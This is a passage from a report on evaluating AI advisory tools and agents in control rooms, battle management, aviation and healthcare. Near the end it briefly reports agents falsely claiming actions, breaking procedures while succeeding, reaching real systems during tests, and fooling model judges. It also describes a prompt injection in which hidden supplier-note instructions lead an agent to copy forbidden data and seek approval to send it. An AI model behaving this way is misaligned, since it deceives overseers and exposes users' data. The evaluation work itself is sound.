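TenneT has eight GridOptions users, so each group in the table would have one member, and the evaluator could not tell an effect of the tool from a difference between two operators. Operators in the same room also talk, so someone in the "never" group would soon hear what the tool recommends. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites when people influence each other, but few grid companies have many control rooms.

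If only the global effect matters, randomising people to have the tool always or never is more efficient. A small control room could instead test its operators without the tool before introducing it and every six months afterwards, using a simulator to avoid taking the tool away during live work. A decline would be a warning of lost skill, although it would be hard to rule out other causes without a comparison group. Letting some crews start using the tool six months later would provide one for that period.

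### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers built AI tools for battle managers, who direct forces during an operation. The official accounts claim large benefits, but their figures mostly compare the AI alone with the human alone.

CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* reports that, after the first experiment, the officer leading the programme said machine support could reduce decision time and improve decision quality. The claim about quality is more modest in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which reports the claim that planning became seven times faster with no more mistakes than humans make.

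The tools in the second experiment chose weapon systems to strike given targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. That was the right comparison for software that leaves the decision to people. But the article's figures describe the machines' output: recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options as human-only teams, and accuracy "on par with human performance".

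The third experiment involved more complex plans and included British and Canadian operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives figures for the machines alone and the humans alone, but again none for the two together.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | No figure |
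| Third experiment | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute, 97% viable for the best tool | No figure |

The speeds for the second experiment come from Major General Robert Claude, who also told reporters that the AI's plans were not necessarily viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans and make the decision.

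Breaking Defense calculated from his figures that the AI produced plans 400 times as fast as people. The whole workflow would be much slower than the AI alone, because someone has to check the plans. If a crew needed one minute to check each plan, ten plans would take just over ten minutes, about six minutes less than the humans took to write three. At two minutes per plan, the crew would be slower with the AI than without it, unless they checked only some of the plans. The useful measure is the time until the crew approves a viable plan.

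The 97% in the third experiment is the best tool's result, while the 48% describes typical human performance. Seven teams took part, and the best of several results is partly luck. If each team's tool produced 50 plans and every tool had a true rate of 90%, the best one would score about 95% on average. That much luck could not explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but an evaluator should test the winning tool again on new scenarios before relying on its score. An evaluator should also test the changed algorithm on new scenarios before relying on the Department of War's statement that one change "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

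Even if the 97% is accurate, the effect of the crew's review remains unknown. If a crew rejected half of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones, the share of viable plans among those it accepted would rise from 97% to 98.4%. Losing a few good plans would matter little, because the software can produce more in seconds. But a crew that changes plans could make them worse. One participant told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that crews expected to change them. Measuring the share of viable plans after those changes would show whether the crew's involvement helped.

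The scenarios may also have been too easy for the AI. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Henley does not report whether the tools made the same kind of weather-related error as in the second experiment, or whether a crew would have caught it. Neither official account gives the number of crews or a margin of error.

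Henley also reports that operators' trust grew during the third experiment, but not how well they recognised the bad plans. Two weeks is too short to show how crews would perform after a year with the tools, or after losing them.

The Air Force may already have some of the missing results, because its researchers collected data on operators' performance and workload during the second experiment. It held a larger follow-up in May 2026. In July its director said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). He also said the results confirmed that human-machine teams could give commanders more viable options. A commander can carry out only some of those options, so the Air Force still needs to show that crews with the tools choose better plans.

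## Evaluating tools that only advise

The Air Force's published figures cover the AI's advice but not what crews did with it. To evaluate a tool that only advises, the evaluator needs a record of the advice, the operator's response and the result for each decision.

### Recording the operator's response

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies a framework for human oversight to air traffic control. In its account, a controller can accept, modify or override an AI recommendation, or seek verification from pilots, supervisors or ground staff. If the risk is high, the controller can also temporarily disable a function and return to manual procedures. In the invented example below, a tool predicts that two aircraft will come too close and recommends that one of them turn 20 degrees left.

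| Response | Example | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The controller orders the 20-degree turn | Time from advice to order, and what the controller checked in between |
| Modify | The controller orders a 10-degree turn | Recommended and actual values, and the reason for the change |
| Reject | The controller tells the other aircraft to climb | The alternative and the reason for it |
| Seek a second source | The controller asks the pilot about nearby storms | Whom the controller asked, the answer, the delay and the final decision |
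| Switch the function off | The controller resolves conflicts manually for an hour | Who authorised it, what prompted it and how long it lasted |

Every record must also include the advice as it appeared on the screen, the time it appeared, the other data the controller could see, and whether the aircraft stayed far enough apart. To judge a rejection, the evaluator has to estimate what the recommended turn would have led to, usually by simulating it. After any of the five responses, controllers may also report a problem to technical support or note it for later analysis, so the record needs a separate field for this.

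Air traffic control systems already log controllers' every action and their conversations with pilots and supervisors, according to Gaube and colleagues. But the log can look the same whether a controller considered the advice and rejected it or never noticed it. The evaluator should therefore add "no response" as a category and review a sample of decisions with controllers after the shift, because asking for written reasons during a conflict would distract them.

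Advice may also make people less inclined to look for a second source. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants given AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and correct answers earned money. Controllers may react differently, so the evaluator should compare how often they seek verification with and without the tool.

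### The pilot diversion study

Operators may respond differently to the same advice when tools present it in different forms or at different moments. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Recommendations* with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. The pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion, a landing somewhere other than the planned destination. Each flew three scenarios alone in a desktop simulator, with a tablet that listed nearby airports and the weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel for each.

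The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight:

- **Neither:** pilots saw the plain list once an emergency had begun.
- **Recommendations:** once an emergency had begun, the tool recommended up to three airports and highlighted weak points in yellow or red.
- **Continuous support:** the tool highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight and adjusted the highlights in an emergency, but never recommended an airport.
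- **Both:** the tool highlighted problems during normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency.

The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. This let them control when its advice would be good.

In the first scenario, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. The tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sound choice, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. In the next, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the tool favoured Casablanca. The researchers expected many pilots to resist this, because four pilots consulted beforehand preferred to stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI support. Without the group that had no AI support, the researchers might have credited the AI with a choice that pilots would have made anyway.

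In the last scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without considering that other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there and fill it up. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool ignored anything not shown in the list, and they warned any pilot who brought up traffic that Hanover was running out of space. The pilots who chose Hanover had not thought about traffic.

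| Group | Chose Hanover |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the group with recommendations and the group with neither was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.02). The study is reasonable evidence that a finished recommendation can keep experts from considering what the tool leaves out. The same test gives p = 0.16 for the group with recommendations against the group with both, so the difference between six and three could easily be chance, and the study is much weaker evidence that continuous support prevents this problem.

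Continuous support also influenced pilots in ways the researchers had not intended. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, which was a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots judged the runways safe but found the red marking hard to ignore, and one said the marking was why he had looked at Hanover.

Pilots given only recommendations did not decide faster than pilots given continuous support. After the engine failure, the three groups with AI support decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than the group without it, but the 85-second difference for recommendations alone was not statistically significant. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, which was also not quite significant (p = 0.07). When Hamburg closed, pilots were under no time pressure, and the groups took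 about equally long to decide.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the direction of the pilots' reasoning. Pilots who see a finished recommendation tend to start from it and look for objections. Those who have followed the situation during the flight can form a plan first and use the recommendation to confirm or challenge it, which takes less time. One pilot compared this to working with a first officer. The first officer will probably agree with a captain who announces a preferred airport, so the captain asks for the first officer's opinion before giving his own.

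Of the 32 pilots, 17 found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. But 30 said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided.

Only one scenario in the study had a serious flaw in the advice, and pilots flew alone, although a second pilot might have mentioned the traffic. The study also covers a single session. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that overreliance on recommendations grew with repeated use, even when people used the AI in brief sessions over a longer period.

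### When a single recommendation works better

A larger experiment with physicians found an advantage for the simplest form of advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose fluids and drugs to support the patient's circulation. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice and withheld the advice in one case. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand without seeing the AI's output.

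| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians made significantly better decisions when given a single recommendation than when given options to avoid. Neither form of advice was significantly better than no advice, so the study does not establish that the tool helps. Still, physicians given a single recommendation did far better than they would have by simply following it.

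Physicians often changed only part of the AI's plan, for example keeping the recommended fluids but adjusting the drugs. When the advice was poor, choices close to the recommendation were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away. A log that records only "followed" or "not followed" would not show this pattern. But a third of the choices that physicians made without advice were also close to what the AI would have recommended. The evaluator therefore needs unaided decisions for comparison, to tell how many apparent modifications began with the advice.

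Seeing a single recommendation also made physicians more likely to choose it, which partly matches what Zhang and colleagues found. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

The physicians may have coped better because the two tasks differed. They could keep the good part of a treatment plan, whereas a pilot has to accept or reject an airport as a whole. The case descriptions also gave physicians evidence against poor advice, but pilots had to think of the traffic themselves. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the form of advice that works better in one operation will also work better in another.

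### When advice arrives after the decision

In emergencies, operators often decide while information is still coming in. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 35 medical providers tested a display for treating severely injured children. A recorded voice described each case while the display summarised the findings. In some cases, the display also recommended for or against a blood transfusion and neurosurgery, but only at the end of the description. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

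Providers made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone did not differ significantly from no AI, or from the summary with the recommendation. The answers providers settled on before seeing the recommendation were also more accurate in the condition that included it (64%) than with the summary alone (55%). The recommendation's content therefore cannot explain that gap, and it may account for only part of the overall benefit.

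The timing of the answers supports this doubt. The AI's recommendation was correct for 306 decisions, but in 103 of them the provider had answered and moved on before it appeared. In another 132, the provider's final answer matched the recommendation, but in 88 of these the provider had chosen that answer before seeing it. The recommendation could therefore have prompted at most 44 correct answers. Showing it earlier would reach more providers, but the AI would have less information.

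A warning delayed by a few seconds can come too late. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation for testing assistants that warn pilots and controllers of conflicts. In early tests with runway conflicts, the assistant took about 7.7 seconds on average to give its first warning, and its speech recognition had an average delay of 5.9 seconds. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers about 540 metres in 7.7 seconds. The evaluator has to add the operator's reaction time before judging whether the warning comes soon enough.

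An evaluator can test the form and timing of advice separately from its content by giving matched groups the same advice and varying only how or when it appears. If an early warning is less accurate than a later one, the test should use each version's real error rate, because operators who get the early warning will have more time but also see more mistakes.

### Why an override rate cannot be read alone

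The override rate is the share of recommendations that operators reject. A low rate may mean that the advice is good, that operators show automation bias, or that they have no time to check it. In the invented example below, operators in three control rooms each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 50.

| | Good advice | Automation bias | Lack of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
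| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 34 of 40 (85%) | 20 of 120 (17%) | 20 of 120 (17%) |
| With enough time to check | 17 of 20 (85%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Without enough time | 17 of 20 (85%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |

An evaluator who knows which recommendations were wrong can calculate the two reliance rates and use them to identify the room with good advice. The evaluator can then separate automation bias from lack of time by comparing decisions according to how much time operators had. Response times alone are not enough, because an experienced operator can recognise good advice in seconds. Busy periods may also bring harder cases, so the evaluator should repeat some of those cases in a simulator with more time. If operators then reject the wrong advice, lack of time was probably the problem.

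If users accept a wrong recommendation, automation bias is only one possible reason. They may lack the skill or evidence to reach the right answer, so the evaluator also has to find out what they decide without advice. In the trauma study, providers gave the same answer as a wrong recommendation in 34 decisions, but they had chosen 26 of those answers before the recommendation appeared. At most eight could have been due to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed a torn knee ligament from scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI were attributed to automation bias.

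Experts rarely have time to check 1,000 recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the decisions in which people agreed with the AI. In the room with automation bias, 100 of the 950 accepted recommendations were wrong, so a random sample of 30 accepted recommendations would have a 96% chance of including at least one wrong one. In the room with good advice, where operators accepted only six wrong recommendations, the chance would be about 17%.

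A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because operators may be catching many errors or may distrust a good tool. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, reasons for rejection and the time reviewers spend. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, since operators could meet it by rejecting good advice.

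### When advice works as an order

Operators may recognise bad advice and follow it anyway because refusing would cause them too much trouble. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The physicians said that judging and overriding the AI was part of their job. In the management cases, following the system was the norm, and workers had to justify departing from it.

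A recruiting director said his team usually followed the AI's recommendation and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the others. At a chain whose software assigned staff to their stations, someone came weekly to check that the crew was following it. One worker said the crew complied for a while after being told off, then went back to working their own way. The acceptance rate in such a workplace would partly measure how recently someone had checked.

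Bank staff had even less authority. The software approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain the result to customers without knowing the reasons. Some knew of circumstances the software had missed, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster, but had few ways to correct the decision. An organisation that calls such a system advisory makes its staff responsible for decisions they have little power to change.

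None of the 16 interviewees worked in a control room, and interviews cannot show how common these pressures are. But some providers in the trauma study similarly feared that ignoring a recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or have legal consequences. A surgical resident thought she might be more afraid to contradict the AI in a real emergency. Gaube and colleagues also warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

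An evaluator can look for this pressure in several ways:

- **Compare the effort.** If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a three-minute form, an operator who rejects 20 recommendations in a shift loses an hour. Requiring a short reason for agreement as well, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes, would make the two more equal.
- **Compare the consequences.** Incident reports and interviews can show whether managers treat an operator who wrongly rejected advice more harshly than one who wrongly followed it.
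- **Look at when people refuse.** Rejections may become rarer when staffing is short, a deadline is close or a supervisor is present, even though the advice is no better.
- **Ask for a private judgement.** Operators can say anonymously what they would have done if the choice had been entirely theirs. A large gap between those answers and their recorded decisions suggests pressure.
- **Check the off switch.** The evaluator should establish who may disable the tool, whether anyone ever has, and whether enough staff are on shift to do the work manually.

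A simulator experiment can test whether targets and reporting rules discourage operators from rejecting wrong advice. Crews handle equivalent cases with the same time and information, first under the usual targets and rules and then without them. Half the crews do this in the opposite order. If crews reject 20% of wrong advice under the usual targets and rules and 60% without them, they can recognise errors that the targets and rules discourage them from acting on, so more training in spotting errors would help little.

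Sometimes an organisation has good reason to expect operators to follow a tool's plan. A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that ignoring the system's plan disrupted everyone else's work. In such cases, the organisation should say openly that the plan is binding and provide a quick way to challenge it. The evaluator should judge such a tool mainly by the AI-alone results, because the operator's review will rarely change the outcome.

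## Evaluating agents that gather information and act

An advisory tool only shows the operator a recommendation, but an agent also acts, and some of its actions may take effect before anyone reviews them.

| | Advisory tool | Agentic system |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit of evaluation** | One recommendation and the operator's response | A whole trajectory, from the goal to the final effect |
| **Ground truth** | Which advice was right | Whether the goal was met without any step breaking a limit (several paths may be right) |
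| **Operator's task** | Accept, modify or reject | Set the goal and limits, approve or veto, intervene, take over |
| **Main failure** | The operator follows wrong advice or rejects right advice | Steps that look acceptable separately add up to harm, or harm occurs before anyone can stop it |
| **Required log** | Advice, response and result | The same, plus every source, tool call, memory entry, approval and effect |
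| **Shelf life of the evidence** | Until the tool or the work around it changes | Often shorter, because memory can change the agent's behaviour without a new software version |

### An overload handled by an agent

Suppose an agent handles the overload that Koster watched. It is allowed to run studies and request redispatch, but needs approval for switching. It reads the line loads, fetches the forecast, runs six studies, asks two producers to change their output and submits a switching plan to the operator. An evaluator who scored only the plan would not notice if the agent had asked the wrong producer for 50 megawatts.

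The agent also determines much of what the operator sees. If it reads the producers' declared output but not the live measurements, its summary will leave out the facility producing an undeclared 70 megawatts. The operator could still find the facility on another screen, but he has little reason to look if the summary seems complete.

To test for this, the evaluator can list the facts that a sound decision requires and record whether the agent retrieves each one, whether it includes it in its summary, and whether the operator takes it into account. In an invented example, the undeclared output matters in 20 runs. The agent retrieves the measurement in 18 of them and includes it in its summary in 12, and the operator takes it into account in nine. In six of the 11 runs where the fact was lost, the agent retrieved it but left it out of the summary, so the developers should start there. A test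 of the operator's situation awareness would have detected the problem but not where it arose.

### What 240 test practices take for granted

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how much confidence existing test methods can justify for such systems in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups.

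| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken it | Narrower claims that evidence might support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specifiability** | They can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance | Agents devise new actions, choose their own sources and gain tools after release | The agent suits one delimited role; testers can recognise unsafe paths; software checks critical actions against set rules |
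| **Stability** | Repeated trials are comparable, results stay valid until a declared change, and the objective stays fixed | Early differences affect later steps, memory builds up, and priorities shift | Testers can tell real change from normal variation and trace its cause; corrections reach all affected memory in time |
| **Composability** | Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents work from one another's output, which nobody can specify in advance | Testers can measure how the whole departs from its parts, examine the messages between agents, trace errors and detect new behaviour |
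| **Supervisability** | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it | Agents are opaque, change over time and can act faster than people can check | Not assessed |

One of their scenarios shows why it is hard to describe an agent's behaviour in advance. An agent proposes reassigning two military units. One is a maintenance unit, which would move between support areas. The other protects the main force and would be removed an hour before that force goes into action. Testers usually group similar cases and test one from each group, but a group called "unit reassignments" would contain both.

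In another scenario, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans are based on different force positions and timetables. The conflict appears only when someone combines the plans, so testing each agent separately would not reveal it.

An agent's choice of sources can also confound an experiment. If it consults different sources in bad weather, the evaluator cannot tell whether the weather or the sources changed the result. Recording the sources and repeating the runs helps separate the two effects.

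Richard and colleagues conclude that published evidence does not adequately support any broad claim about such a system's behaviour. They think the ten narrower claims in the table could be supported if the methods mature. The weak point is usually the argument that connects a test result to behaviour in operation.

They did not assess human supervision because that requires experiments with people, which the practices they collected did not cover, and because evaluators must measure how an agent normally performs before they can judge whether operators rely on it appropriately. They call this the largest gap, and it is a serious one because human oversight depends on operators being able to supervise the agent.

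The review is more useful for identifying what to test than for showing how badly existing tests fail. It infers the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods rather than from running tests, and classified programmes may already have solved some of them. Many of the remedies it discusses come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

### Scoring the path as well as the result

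Agents can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". On retail and airline tasks, it counted a success as corrupt if the agent had broken a procedure, departed from the user's intent or left a question unanswered. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 76 to 78% of those by a Mistral model. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator can't tell whether they do by checking only the result.

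Checking only the agent's final message is weaker still, because an agent can report that it has changed a booking without having done so. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on customer-service and other business tasks, checking only the message overstated the success of four systems by 10.5 to 11 percentage points compared with also checking their actions and the resulting state of the database.

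*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, and its rule for success would also suit a control room. A run succeeds only if the agent achieves every goal and never breaks a safety constraint. Every other run counts either as unsafe or as safe but incomplete. This distinction is useful because an agent that stops and calls the operator is much easier to manage than one that finishes the job dangerously.

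For the grid agent, the goal might be to bring every line within its limit. The constraints might be that it never requests switching near a maintenance crew before someone has phoned the crew, never gives up N-1 security without approval and never exceeds its redispatch budget. These constraints let the agent choose its own sequence of actions, so the evaluation doesn't penalise sound alternatives to a prescribed one.

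Reading thousands of steps takes a long time, so developers often have a second language model score them. Richard and colleagues report that in the first benchmark comparing these judges with expert ratings, no judge did well on every type of task. In another experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. The evaluator should therefore check the constraints against logged actions and their effects, and use a model judge mainly to choose which runs a person should read.

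Richard and colleagues also point to failures, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, in which agents under test reached real systems. Evaluators therefore need to check separately that the test environment contains the agent.

### Why one successful run proves little

Even a very reliable agent can fail often on a long task. If each step succeeds with the same probability, the steps are independent and any error spoils the run, then:

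chance of completing the task = (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99^50). To complete it 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

The calculation rests on rough assumptions. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors would succeed about 78% of the time. But one error can also cause others, for example when an agent bases ten studies on one wrong reading. The calculation shows why short tests can mislead about a long task, but it cannot replace full-length runs. For this reason, *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting an agent's robustness by task length, although its design for the Brazilian armed forces is still untested.

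Repetition causes a similar problem. An agent that succeeds on 90% of events has about a 43% chance of handling eight independent events in a row without a failure (0.9^8). If a control room has eight such events a week, operators should expect at least one failure in most weeks.

The average also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. Suppose agent A succeeds in 90% of runs on every scenario, while agent B always succeeds on nine scenarios out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but operators could take over the tenth kind of event from agent B, whereas they would have to watch agent A on every event because it could fail on any of them.

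Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that separates the two:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

Agent A scores 0.64 and agent B scores 1. An agent that always fails scores as high on this measure as one that always succeeds, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues also compare which actions an agent takes in repeated runs and in what order, because behavior that varies between runs is harder to audit. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even as accuracy rose.

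The evaluator needs enough runs to measure consistency. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses a common estimate of the chance of k successes in a row:

estimate = groups of k runs that all succeeded ÷ all possible groups of k runs

With ten runs and k = 8, there are 45 possible groups of eight runs. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs scores 1 ÷ 45, or about 2%, while one that succeeds in nine scores 20% and one that succeeds in all ten scores 100%. A single run can change the estimate by 80 percentage points, so ten runs are far too few for this purpose.

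Many benchmarks use even fewer. AeroCopilotBench and *ClawTrack* (2026) run each task three times, and *WRIT* (2026) runs each four times. An agent with a 90% success rate would pass all three runs 73% of the time, so three runs expose only gross inconsistency. A control room can run its few most dangerous scenarios 50 or 100 times without operators, then use crews only for a smaller selection of the resulting trajectories. That selection should include failures and near misses as well as typical runs.

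Some runs should also include faults, such as a measurement that arrives late or a load calculation that times out. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate with faults by the success rate without them, so an agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 60% scores two thirds.

### When the agent changes during the evaluation

Repeated test runs usually start with the same memory and tools, but a deployed agent accumulates memory and may gain new tools. These changes make a live evaluation hard to interpret, as a study from IT operations shows.

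In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) gave an agent to the eight engineers who took turns dealing with faults in an online data service. The team kept runbooks, documents that explain how to diagnose and fix known problems. For each fault ticket, the agent searched the runbooks, decided which logs and other tools to consult, and posted its findings on the ticket, typically within 36 seconds. The engineers still decided what to do. In a second phase, another agent compared the first agent's findings with how the engineers had solved the problem, and suggested improvements to the runbook.

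The study covered 232 live tickets over 17 weeks. The averages below come from its weekly totals.

| | Phase 1 (8 weeks) | Phase 2 (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average time to resolve an automatic alarm | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Average time to resolve a customer's ticket | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
| Runbook updates | 28 | 21 |
| Updates per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |

D'Antonio and Xie report that incidents were resolved faster. This is consistent with the first phase, when the average time to resolve an alarm fell from 8.3 days in the first three weeks to 2.1 days in the last five. But the improvement did not continue in the second phase, and nobody had measured resolution times before the agent was deployed. A few difficult tickets in the third week could explain much of the early decline.

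The agent meant to encourage runbook updates also had no visible benefit. Updates per ticket fell by more than half after it was introduced, but the engineers had twice as many tickets and may have had less time to write. They may also have already filled the most obvious gaps, and one incident could create several tickets. The engineers praised the system, but the figures do not show whether it helped.

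The tools changed throughout the study, and by the second phase the developers had turned simple search functions into agents with their own instructions. The two phases therefore tested different systems. An evaluator may be unable to prevent such changes in a live operation, but can record the version of every model, instruction and tool with each ticket. Measuring the time to diagnosis, which D'Antonio and Xie wished they had done, would also help because repairs can take days for reasons unrelated to the agent.

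They also advise against letting an agent read its own feedback directly, because the agent can treat an earlier mistake as evidence for a bad solution. In their study, an engineer reviewed each suggested edit before it entered the runbook, and one reviewer rejected an instruction to check a log file that did not exist. An evaluator can test for this kind of error by planting a false entry in the agent's memory, running related scenarios and counting how often the entry affects a later plan. The evaluator can then correct the entry and check whether the effect disappears.

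An agent's memory can also mislead the operator. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a naval picture across shifts and passes on its own inferences together with the observations, so the incoming officer can't tell them apart. A handover test could ask officers which items someone had observed and which the agent had inferred.

The evaluator can check whether the agent has changed since its approval by keeping a frozen copy with its original memory and giving both versions the same sample of recent inputs. Each version needs several runs because the two may differ by chance. If the agent in service breaks a constraint in 8 of 100 runs and the frozen copy in 1 of 100, the memory the agent has built up since approval has probably made it worse, and the original test results no longer apply.

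### How many requests an operator can check

Organisations often rely on a person's approval to keep an agent safe. Whether that person has time to check is a matter of arithmetic:

checking time per hour = requests per hour × time to check one request

If an agent submits 60 requests an hour and each takes 90 seconds to check, an hour's requests take 90 minutes to check. An operator who can spend half of each hour on approvals can check 20 requests, so 60 would take three operators. The evaluator should use the busiest hour for this calculation, because agents often produce the most requests when operators have the least time.

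People who receive too many approval requests tend to stop checking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of these incidents, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Some users would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. Control-room operators have stricter procedures, but they can also run out of time to check requests.

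One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites and declined some high-risk tasks. Evaluators of such a scheme also have to test whether the software classifies each action correctly, because operators aren't asked to approve a dangerous action that it classifies as routine.

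Two nursing studies show the difference between reviewing everything and reviewing only what the software flags. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed both, among 28 reports in total. Thirteen of the reports described systems that met the review's three criteria for agentic behaviour. The system had to take several steps towards a goal, change its next step according to what it found, and use a tool, act or hand over a case when needed. Only two of the 13 reports evaluated nurses' live work with AI. Four were about robots and involved neither nurses nor patients.

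In one of the live studies, patients at an outpatient reception spoke mainly to a chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the software detected uncertainty. Among the 2,164 patients analysed, satisfaction averaged 3.91 with the chatbot and nurse and 3.39 with nurses alone. But the software failed to flag six of the 40 answers that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. With so few cases, the true share of missed answers could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%.

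In the other study, an AI system made 1,606 phone calls to prepare patients for medical procedures, and a registered nurse reviewed and signed off every call. The researchers estimated that review took 8.9 minutes per patient, while nurses said preparation usually took 20 minutes. The saving is uncertain because the researchers inferred the 8.9 minutes from the gaps between nurses' sign-offs, excluding gaps of 40 minutes or more, and had no comparison group working in the usual way at the same time. Even at 8.9 minutes each, reviewing 1,606 calls would take about 240 hours.

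Neither study established the effect on nurses' total workload. El Arab and colleagues found no report in their collection that tested what happens after an AI error, such as who responds and how the patient obtains redress. Two live studies with different designs cannot show which kind of review is better, but they do show that an evaluator has to count both the time people spend reviewing and the errors that never reach a reviewer.

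### Planting bad plans at the approval step

To learn whether human approval catches bad actions, an evaluator has to include some among the requests people review. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, where 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor the summary totals of some invoices, but nothing else from them. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

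The researchers gave each group of 20 volunteers a different approval screen:

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
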